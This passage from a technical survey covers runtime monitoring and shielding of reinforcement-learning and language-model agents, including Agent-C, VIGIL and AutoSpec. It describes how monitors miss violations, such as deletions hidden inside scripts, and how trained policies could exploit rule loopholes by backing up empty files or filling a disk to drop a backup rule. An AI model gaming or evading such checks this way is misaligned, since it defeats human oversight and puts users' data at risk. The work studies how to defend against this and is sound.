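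The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. If water could flow in faster than 2 litres per second, the tank might overflow despite the shield. If it never flowed in faster than 1 litre per second, the shield would still block the agent from opening the valve at 94 litres, although this would be safe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks no more than its model requires, but with a coarse model it can still block many safe actions.

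If the environment contradicts the model, the shield can stop blocking actions altogether. The construction counts such cases as wins for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In the water-tank game, all these cases lead to a single state from which the agent always wins, so the shield would allow every action from then on. A real system would need a fallback, such as stopping the agent or alerting a person, and the proof does not cover the safety of that fallback.

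The labels have to be correct too, because a single false report of a backup moves the shield to "backup done" for good.

Finally, a shield guarantees only that the agent obeys the rule it is given. It would enforce the agent's habit "no delete before a read" just as reliably as the supervisor's rule. The same is true of every method below.

### Learning the environment model from traces

Alshiekh and colleagues describe the need for a model as their approach's main downside. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) learns the model from the traces an agent produces during training. As the traces accumulate, the method updates the model and rebuilds the shield. Waga and colleagues still supply the safety rule by hand.

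A variant of the state-merging algorithm RPNI learns the model. Early in training there are few traces to contradict a merge, so standard RPNI would merge states that differ and treat many safe actions as dangerous. The variant merges two states only if the traces contain the same sufficiently long sequence of steps from both. It also treats any action the agent has not yet tried in a state as safe, because otherwise the agent could never explore.

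This optimism weakens the guarantee. In the clean-up example, the agent might have to lose a file before the shield learned to block scheduling without a backup. Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if the learned model covers everything the real system can do, but the model usually doesn't early in training. They argue that the shield becomes safe in the limit if the agent eventually tries every available action and its training episodes are long enough.

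Dynamic shielding reduced the number of episodes with undesired behaviour on all seven simulated tasks tested. In a car-racing task the reduction was about 77%, but in a grid world with a second robot that moved at random, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. Merging also made the final controllers in the grid world less safe, probably because the shield blocked some useful exploration. They avoided undesired behaviour in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for controllers trained without a shield. Thousands of violations may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when an agent is learning on real files.

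### Penalties and training losses

Instead of blocking violations, a trainer can penalise them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An automaton for each rule runs alongside the agent and emits a cost when the agent breaks the rule. The method, PPO-LTL, then trains the policy to maximise

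`reward - λ * (cost - d)`

where d is the permitted average cost. While the cost is above d, the algorithm raises λ, which makes violations more expensive. When the cost falls below d, it lowers λ again. A policy can therefore meet the constraint while still breaking the rules occasionally. The method comes with a proof about how training converges, but the proof does not exclude violations.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method three times in two simulated environments, CARLA and ZonesEnv. CARLA is a driving simulator, and ZonesEnv has a robot that moves between coloured zones.

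| Method | Collision rate, CARLA | Route completion, CARLA | Wall hits, ZonesEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.262 | 0.013 | 3.7% |
| PPO with a shield | 0.267 | 0.072 | 12.0% |
| PPO-LTL, strict limit | 0.143 | 0.077 | 4.3% |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed limit | 0.170 | 0.236 | 4.7% |

PPO-LTL reduced collisions in CARLA, but the results varied so much between the three runs that they are weak evidence. It did not reduce wall hits in ZonesEnv. The strict version exceeded its cost limit in CARLA, averaging 0.25 against a limit of 0.02.

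The shield did worst in ZonesEnv, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the robot's continuous motion. A shield with a rule against hitting walls and an accurate model of this motion would never let the robot hit one, so this shield presumably lacked the rule, the model or both, and a shield whose assumptions fail can be worse than no shield.

The rule can also become part of the training loss. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, study policies that learn from recorded runs by predicting the next step, much as a language model predicts the next word. Their loss is

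`α * logic loss + (1 - α) * prediction loss`

The logic loss is the negative logarithm of the estimated probability that a run generated by the policy obeys the rule. The method estimates this probability by sampling runs from the policy and passing them through a probabilistic version of the rule's automaton. The calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust the policy to raise the probability. The method needs no model of the environment, and the rule can be any LTLf formula, including "eventually reach the goal".

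Ansarifard and colleagues tested two kinds of policy on one small grid with the rule "never enter a cell with a bomb". With α = 0.8, a Trajectory Transformer hit a bomb in 47.0% of episodes, down from 64.7%. A Decision Transformer hit a bomb every time with α at 0.4 or below. With α = 0.6 it avoided the bombs but never reached the goal, and with α = 0.8 it avoided the bombs and reached the goal every time. That zero bomb rate was only observed in a small test, and nothing would stop the policy from entering a bomb cell in a situation the test did not include.

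In some experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues combined shields with penalties by penalising the learner whenever the shield corrected it. The learner stayed safe, but in one grid world the penalties led it to take a longer route than necessary.

### Checking an agent's tool calls before they run

A model of the whole environment is rarely available for a language-model agent that deals with users, websites and databases. But the software that runs the agent receives each tool call before executing it, so it can check the call against the history.

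Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system of this kind called Agent-C. In its language, the backup rule is

`Before(delete(file = f1), True, backup(file = f2), f1 == f2)`

Before deleting a file, the agent must have called the backup tool on the same file. (`True` means that this applies to every file.) The rule can also refer to the results of earlier calls, so it could require that the backup succeeded. Agent-C handles each proposed call as follows:

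1. It adds the call to the trace without running it.
2. It asks a solver whether the extended trace has at least one continuation that satisfies the rules.
3. If so, it runs the call. If not, it discards the call and has the model generate another.
4. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C issues a harmless call that only records an error message for the model to read.

This check is weaker than a shield's. A shield checks whether the agent can avoid a violation whatever the environment does, while Agent-C checks only whether some continuation avoids one. Agent-C would therefore let the agent schedule a clean-up without a backup unless a separate rule forbade it.

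Agent-C also accepts rules about later calls, such as "after opening a file, close it". Opening a file always passes the check, because the agent could still close it. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the session in an error state. It can report this violation but cannot force the agent to close the file. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally obeys the rules, assuming no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime.

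Agent-C was tested on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, with rules based on the written policies for each domain. The table shows the share of runs that followed the rules, and the share that also completed the task.

| Model and tasks | Followed the rules, without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Also completed the task, without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
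| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% | 100% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7% | 100% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

The 100% results are expected from the proof, so they mainly confirm that the software works. The task results are more informative, because a blocker could easily have made the agents useless. Part of the improvement comes from how success was defined, since a run that completed its task but broke a rule counted as a failure.

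Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which a user asks for something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. The protection slows the agent down, and with the model Qwen3-32B the average ordinary task took 480 seconds instead of 333.

VIGIL, the monitor by Li and colleagues, applies similar checks to "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. A language model translates each skill's documentation into formal rules, and a solver checks the agent's calls against them. VIGIL blocks a call that breaks a prohibition or skips a required earlier step. If the agent could still fulfil a duty, VIGIL checks it only when the run ends.

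One example concerns software that finds moving objects in video from a car. The rule requires the agent to validate an intermediate result before using it. In one run, the agent estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate without validating it, then validated only the final output. Each call looked acceptable by itself. VIGIL found the violation because its rule requires the validated result and the used result to be the same object.

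Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, Progent and a language-model judge on 152 recorded runs. AgentSpec and Progent decide on one proposed action at a time, while the judge reads the whole run.

| System | Violations detected, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

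These numbers measure detection in recorded runs, so they do not show whether an agent could still finish its work after being blocked. In a further study of 216 runs, which used skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, 34 of which Li and colleagues confirmed as violations. Here too the calls had no real effects, because the researchers had replaced the external programs with stand-ins that only logged them.

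VIGIL can miss a violation that happens inside a script. In one run, the agent called a script that created an archive and then deleted the original file without the required integrity check in between. VIGIL detected only the call to the script. A backup rule would have the same gap if an agent could delete files through a script of its own.

Errors in translating the documentation can cause false alarms. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk". VIGIL then flagged an agent for moving a single appointment, which the original rule allowed.

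## When can a mined rule be trusted to constrain a policy?

Kouteili and colleagues use the computer game FrozenLake to show how a rule can fit every trace in a sample and still fail in use. In the game, a player crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal and loses by stepping into one of three holes. Their miner starts with two runs that reach the goal and two that end in a hole. It looks for an objective and a safety rule, and another program builds a controller that satisfies both.

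The miner correctly infers that the player must eventually reach the goal, but its safety rule is "never move up", because both failed runs include an upward move and neither successful run does. After each new fall, Kouteili and colleagues add the failed run to the negative traces and mine again.

| Traces | Mined safety rule | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 successes, 2 falls | never move up | goes straight down and falls into a hole |
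| 2 successes, 3 falls | never enter hole 0 or hole 1 | falls into hole 2 |
| 2 successes, 4 falls | never enter hole 0, 1 or 2 | wins consistently |

The miner needed four falls to learn about three holes. It could not have learned about hole 2 earlier, because no run had entered it.

The final rule compares the player's position with the positions of the holes, so it also works on other boards. Kouteili and colleagues tested this on 50 boards with the holes and the goal in new places. Rules mined from a single board won 24 games with eight traces, 42 with 16 and all 50 with 24. When the traces came from varied boards, 16 were enough to win all 50. Imitation learners, which copy successful runs, won at most 42 games after 1,000 demonstrations on varied boards.

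The mined rules had a similar advantage over imitation in the taxi game, but in CliffWalking the automaton learner Alergia matched them after only four demonstrations on varied boards. In blackjack, each run was labelled by whether it followed a chosen strategy, and the miner reproduced three strategies from 8 to 24 traces. Alergia did equally well there because a blackjack decision depends only on the cards in view.

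Learning from accidents works in these games because accidents do no lasting harm. The game labels each fall immediately, and the next run starts with an intact board. Kouteili and colleagues could generate as many failed runs as they liked, through random walks and deliberate departures from winning paths. An agent that works on real files has no such reset. If the miner needs an example of each kind of violation in the logs before it can forbid that kind, at least one file will be lost for each kind that is missing.

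A person can provide negative examples without the harm by stopping the agent just before each violation. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* on three Atari games, in which they declared certain outcomes catastrophic. For four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate these decisions and took over. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where they were easy to recognise. In Road Runner, where they were more varied, the agent's deaths fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

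### Enforcement changes the agent's runs

A miner usually learns from runs that the agent produced without the rule. Once a shield enforces the rule, the agent produces different runs. Because of this distribution shift, the rule may be less accurate on the new runs than it was on the old logs.

The rule `not(r U d)` from the set-cover example blocks "read, delete" but misses "list, delete". Suppose a test set from the old logs contains 99 unsafe runs of the first kind and one of the second, so the rule catches 99% of the violations. Once the rule is enforced, the agent can no longer complete "read, delete". If training rewards it for deleting files quickly, it may learn to list a folder first, which takes less time than a backup. The rule then misses every violation that still occurs. The agent need not intend to evade the rule, because trial and error favours any shortcut the rule leaves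 open.

In Road Runner, too, the agent reached situations as it learned that differed from those the person had labelled, and the Blocker failed in some of them. In Pong, by contrast, a single Blocker worked on agents with different designs, even one that had earlier learned to seek out the forbidden zone. That zone is just the bottom of the screen, so the Blocker had only a simple rule to learn. Distribution shift is probably a greater danger for rules about violations that can take many forms.

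A policy can also come to depend on its shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that policies trained with a shield committed more violations once it was removed than policies trained without one. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests gradually lifting the shield as the policy becomes safe. The 2022 result is a reason to test the policy without its shield before lifting it in settings where violations matter.

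False blocks are even harder to notice once a rule is enforced. If a shield blocks a harmless action, the logs will never contain a run in which the agent took that action safely. A miner that learns only from these logs therefore gets no evidence that the rule is wrong.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests a shield that learns while the agent trains. The shield knows which outcomes each action can have and estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience. It blocks actions that look too risky, but it cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one the agent has hardly tried. In one of five simulated environments, the agent's task is to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without being dragged in. About 4% of the final policy's runs there were unsafe, both with the learned shield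 and with a shield given the true probabilities. But the policy trained with the learned shield earned less than half as much reward, 8.27 compared with 19.86.

Caution did not always make the agent safer either. In an aircraft simulation, the agent first found an imperfect route, and a cautious shield then kept it on that route because the alternatives were less familiar. Brorholt and colleagues partly solve this by letting the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and act at random. Without this exception, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the environments. Random actions are acceptable in a simulator, but on real files they would include deletions that the rule forbids.

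Collecting new labels from a person is safer. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an older method from robotics, DAgger, in which an expert gives the right action for situations the learner has reached. For a mined rule, this would mean running the constrained agent on copies of files, having a person label the new runs and mining again. The count towards the earlier bound of 1,035 safe traces would also have to restart with these runs.

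### Revising expert rules from labelled runs

*AutoSpec* automates part of this maintenance for language-model agents. It starts with safety rules written by experts and revises them using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In deployment, the labels could come from users who approve or reject the agent's actions. Each round has four steps:

1. The tool applies the current rules to the labelled runs and collects the false alarms and the misses.
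2. A logic solver looks for the smallest combination of predicates that is true in the misses but not in the false alarms.
3. The tool turns the result into possible edits, such as an extra condition, an exception or a new rule.
4. It scores each edited set of rules on the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it improves on the current set.

In the paper's main example, a rule flags every script that makes a network call. Nine of the flagged scripts are harmless package installers, so the tool adds an exception for them. The rule also misses a script that steals credentials through a different kind of call. The tool therefore adds a rule against reading credentials and contacting an external host.

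The evaluation used 291 traces, 191 from agents that run Python code and 100 from simulated household robots. The F1 score in the table combines the share of unsafe traces that a method flags with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Method | F1, code | False alarms / misses | F1, household | False alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.698 | 31 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| Language-model classifier | 0.813 | 0 / 12 | 0.881 | 9 / 4 |
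| Edits without the logic solver | 0.480 | 0 / 26 | 0.667 | 0 / 26 |
| Random edits | 0.692 | 32 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| *AutoSpec* | 0.980 | 2 / 0 | 0.933 | 4 / 3 |

On the code traces, false alarms fell from 31 to 2. The household rules at first raised no false alarms but missed 35 unsafe runs. The revision reduced the misses to 3 but introduced 4 false alarms.

These scores are less certain than they look. The paper describes them as results on held-out runs, but the household counts add up to all 52 unsafe traces in the dataset, so they must include traces that the tool learned from. For code, the counts imply 38 unsafe traces for the other methods and 48 for AutoSpec, so the rows do not come from the same test. The safe code traces may also have been too easy, because a language model wrote them with instructions to avoid triggering the security predicates from which the tool builds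 its rules.

A separate test on unseen tasks is better evidence. The tool learned from 70% of the tasks and was scored on the other 30%, where it reached an F1 of 0.957 for code and 0.842 for household robots. On the household tasks, the rules missed about one unsafe run in nine, and one alarm in five was false. But the split was random, so the unseen tasks came from the same datasets and were run by the same kind of agent. The paper argues that rules need to evolve because models, tools and prompts change, but this test doesn't include any such change.

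The learned rules also judge each event on its own, so they are not temporal in the sense used here. A run counts as unsafe if any rule fires on any event. The rule about stolen credentials catches a single script that reads the credentials and sends them, but not an agent that reads them in one step and sends them in another. A predicate such as "the agent has already made a backup" would get around this limit, but someone has to write it. The code runs averaged only 1.4 events, so they hardly test memory of earlier steps. The tool can start from an almost empty rule, but it still relies on its predefined library of predicates.

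### Repairing a rule when no action is allowed

A shield can become useless, or stop the agent from completing its task, when its designers' assumptions about the environment no longer hold. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) repairs the specification when this happens, using the GR(1) form, which separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the agent.

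The main example is a pump in a mine. One guarantee requires the pump to run after the water gets high, and another requires it to stay off after methane appears, because the pump could ignite the gas. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, either choice breaks a guarantee, so the shield has no action to allow.

The repair program monitors the assumptions while the agent works. When it detects a violation, it pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to fit what happened. It then checks whether some controller can still meet all the guarantees. If not, it weakens the guarantees as well, and builds a new shield. In the mine, it ends up requiring the pump to run only if the water is high and there is no methane.

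Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a mine where the assumption held, then tested them in one where the assumption sometimes failed. A run counted as a success if it satisfied the repaired guarantees.

| Method | Success in training | Success in the changed mine | Reward in the changed mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learned policy with the repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
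| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Constrained training, CPO | 100% | 1% | −780 |
| Constrained training, PPO-Lagrangian | 100% | 1% | −691 |

When the fixed shield found no allowed action, it let the agent take any action. The two constrained-training methods, which use no shield, also failed as soon as the assumption was violated.

The second test used the submarine game Seaquest, in which oxygen suddenly began to run out twice as fast. The fixed shield's success rate fell from 100% to zero. The repairing shield prevented the submarine from running out of oxygen in every trial by dropping the requirements to keep rescuing divers at two of the depths.

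The experiments show that automatic repair can keep an agent working safely, provided the repaired rules are acceptable. The method's proof guarantees that some controller can satisfy the new rules, but not that the requirements lost in the repair were unimportant. In the mine, the program could have resolved the conflict just as well by dropping the rule about methane. Georgescu and colleagues chose to weaken the pumping rule because they judged an explosion to be the greater danger. A person has to make that judgement, but the repair runs without human review.

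The same choice would arise for an agent that has to delete old files and back up each one first. If the backup disk fills up, a repair could drop either the deletion task or the backup rule. If the agent can fill the disk itself, a policy that trains with automatic repair might also learn that a full disk removes the backup rule. Neither experiment tested this risk, because the agent could not cause the change.

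### Conditions for enforcement

Kamath and colleagues measured Agent-C's 100% compliance against rules based on written policies. A mined rule has no written policy to give it authority, so it should meet some conditions before it can block actions.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is a safety property | The agent can delete first and satisfy the rule with a later backup, so the shield never has a reason to block the delete | Proof |
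| A safe action always exists | The shield must either stop the agent or let it break the rule | Proof and experiment |
| The shield knows the propositions before the action, and the policy cannot alter them | The shield acts too late, or on false information | Experiment for wrong information, argument for tampering by the policy |
| Held-out runs give separate rates of false blocks and misses | A good overall score hides a rule that is useless or dangerous | Experiment and calculation |
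| A person has reviewed the rule | The shield enforces habits and coincidences | Argument |
| People test the rule again when the tools or the policy change | The agent finds actions that the rule does not cover | Experiment for changed environments, argument for changed tools |

A shield can fail if its lookahead is too short. Brorholt and colleagues built an environment in which the agent chooses between two roads and then stays on its road for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but may lead into an unsafe state. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of runs when the shield had a 75-step lookahead, and in none when it had a 100-step lookahead.

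The model that the shield uses for planning can also be wrong, especially if it comes from the same logs as the rule. Suppose an agent has scheduled a clean-up 20 times, and the system never deleted the file before the agent's next step. The obvious estimate of the probability of such a deletion is zero, but if the true probability were 14%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 attempts. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows in experiments that shields based on single estimates can violate their safety limits. The paper's shield uses a range for each probability and plans for the worst value in it. With high confidence, this keeps the risk of a violation below a chosen limit, and the shield blocks fewer actions as more data are collected.

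Some propositions, such as whether a deleted file was the last copy, become known only after an action. A rule that depends on such a proposition can detect a violation but not prevent it. This limitation is easy to overlook when rules are tested on complete runs. *AutoSpec*'s traces include events from before and after each action, and its scoring would credit a rule even if it fired too late to prevent the violation.

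Other propositions are available in time but may be wrong. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) found that an agent was less likely to reach unsafe states with a shield that allows for errors in what the agent perceives than with shields that assume perfect perception. For the backup rule, a cautious labelling function would report a backup only after checking the copy, and would treat any doubt as "no backup". This would lead to more false blocks but fewer lost files.

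An agent might also make a proposition true without doing what the proposition stands for. It could back up an empty file, or store the copy in a folder it then deletes. The evidence for this condition is indirect, because the planted bank record that defeated a rule in the study by Kekatos and colleagues simulated an outside attacker and did not come from the agent. Still, any policy trained against a rule has an incentive to find such loopholes. The shield should therefore get its information from a source the agent cannot write to, such as a backup server that compares the copy with the original.

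The share of unsafe runs a rule catches and the share of safe runs it blocks are more useful than F1 for deciding whether to enforce it, because F1 also depends on how common unsafe runs are. In the household test of *AutoSpec*, the revised rules flagged 49 of 52 unsafe runs and 4 of 48 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.93. About half of those runs were unsafe, far more than one would hope for in practice. If only 1% of 10,000 new runs were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the rules would catch about 94 of the 100 unsafe runs and block 825 of the 9,900 safe ones, and F1 would fall to 0.18. From these two counts, a user can decide whether preventing 94 violations is worth 825 interruptions.

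A small test can also fail to reveal that a rule misses violations. The revised code rules missed none of 48 unsafe traces, but even if all 48 had been new and independent, a rule that misses 6% of violations would pass such a test about one time in 20. The test runs should also differ from the mining runs in the ways that new situations will. For example, the CliffWalking rule mined from a single board was correct on that board but usually failed on others.

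**Human review.** Anyone who knows FrozenLake would immediately reject the rule "never move up", and the owner of the files would probably reject "no delete before a read" just as quickly. Nobody has measured how many bad mined rules human review would catch. In a user study of *AutoSpec*, ten practitioners rated its rules 4.97 out of 5 for interpretability, compared with 3.45 for a language-model classifier's explanations. But the participants saw the correct label for each run, so the study did not test whether they could recognise a wrong rule.

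There are reasons to doubt that they always could. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of common misconceptions about LTL, questions the belief that people who use the logic understand it. Mined formulas can be especially hard to read. In FrozenLake, one of the correct rules has the form

`G(h0 <-> (h1 or h2))`

which means that the player is in hole 0 exactly when it is in hole 1 or hole 2. Since the player cannot be in two places at once, this holds only if it is in none of the holes. A reviewer could easily reject this correct rule, or accept a similar one that is wrong.

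A better test would ask reviewers questions with right answers. *STL* (2023) does this for robot plans by asking people whether a specification guarantees a win in capture the flag. For mined rules, reviewers could also label test runs like those that Roy and Huang's active learner generates, which they can do without knowing formal logic.

The mine and Seaquest experiments show that a shield can go from complete success to complete failure after one change in the environment. Not every change has this effect, since the Pong Blocker kept working on new agents, but it is hard to know in advance which changes matter. A new tool is an obvious reason to test again, because it may delete files in a way that the labelling function does not recognise. Further training of the policy is a less obvious reason, but the agent can learn new ways to use the same tools.

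A fixed collection of known violations is useful because testers can easily replay it after every update, but it only reveals old problems. To find new ones, testers have to run the updated agent with the rule in force, in an environment where mistakes are harmless.

### Using a rule as an alarm

A rule that fails one of these conditions may still be worth keeping. A monitor can check the rule and alert a person, or ask for approval before a risky action, without blocking anything by itself. This use suits most newly mined rules.

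An alarm helps in different ways depending on which condition fails. If a rule such as "the agent eventually makes a backup" is not a safety property, a monitor can check it at the end of the run and remind someone to make the backup. If a proposition becomes known only after the action, the alarm comes too late to prevent the first violation, but it may prevent the next. If no safe action exists, the agent can pause while a person decides what to give up. In the mine example, the program could propose its repair to an engineer instead of applying it.

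For rules with many false blocks, the natural compromise is for the agent to ask a person for approval. The agent waits before the deletion, so the person can still prevent the harm, and a false alarm causes a short delay instead of a failed task. But in the household calculation above, the agent would ask for approval in about 919 of 10,000 runs, and only one request in ten would concern a real violation. A person who approves nine harmless requests in a row may stop reading them carefully. Saunders and colleagues had a related problem, estimating that their method would need years of human labour for some other Atari games.

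Running a mined rule silently for a while is an easy way to find out whether it should be enforced. The monitor records the actions it would have blocked but lets the agent take them. Because harmless actions still go ahead, developers can use the logs to identify which blocks would have been mistakes. An active shield hides such mistakes by stopping the actions that would reveal them. Silent running doesn't protect against harm, though, and it can't show how the policy would adapt to enforcement, so it complements a test with the rule in force.

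Each approval or rejection also provides a label for the next round of mining, the kind of feedback that *AutoSpec* is designed to use. If people review only the runs that the rule flags, they will correct its false alarms but never learn about its misses, so they also need to check a random sample of unflagged runs. That sample has to be large when violations are rare. If one unflagged run in 1,000 contains a violation, a reviewer has to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
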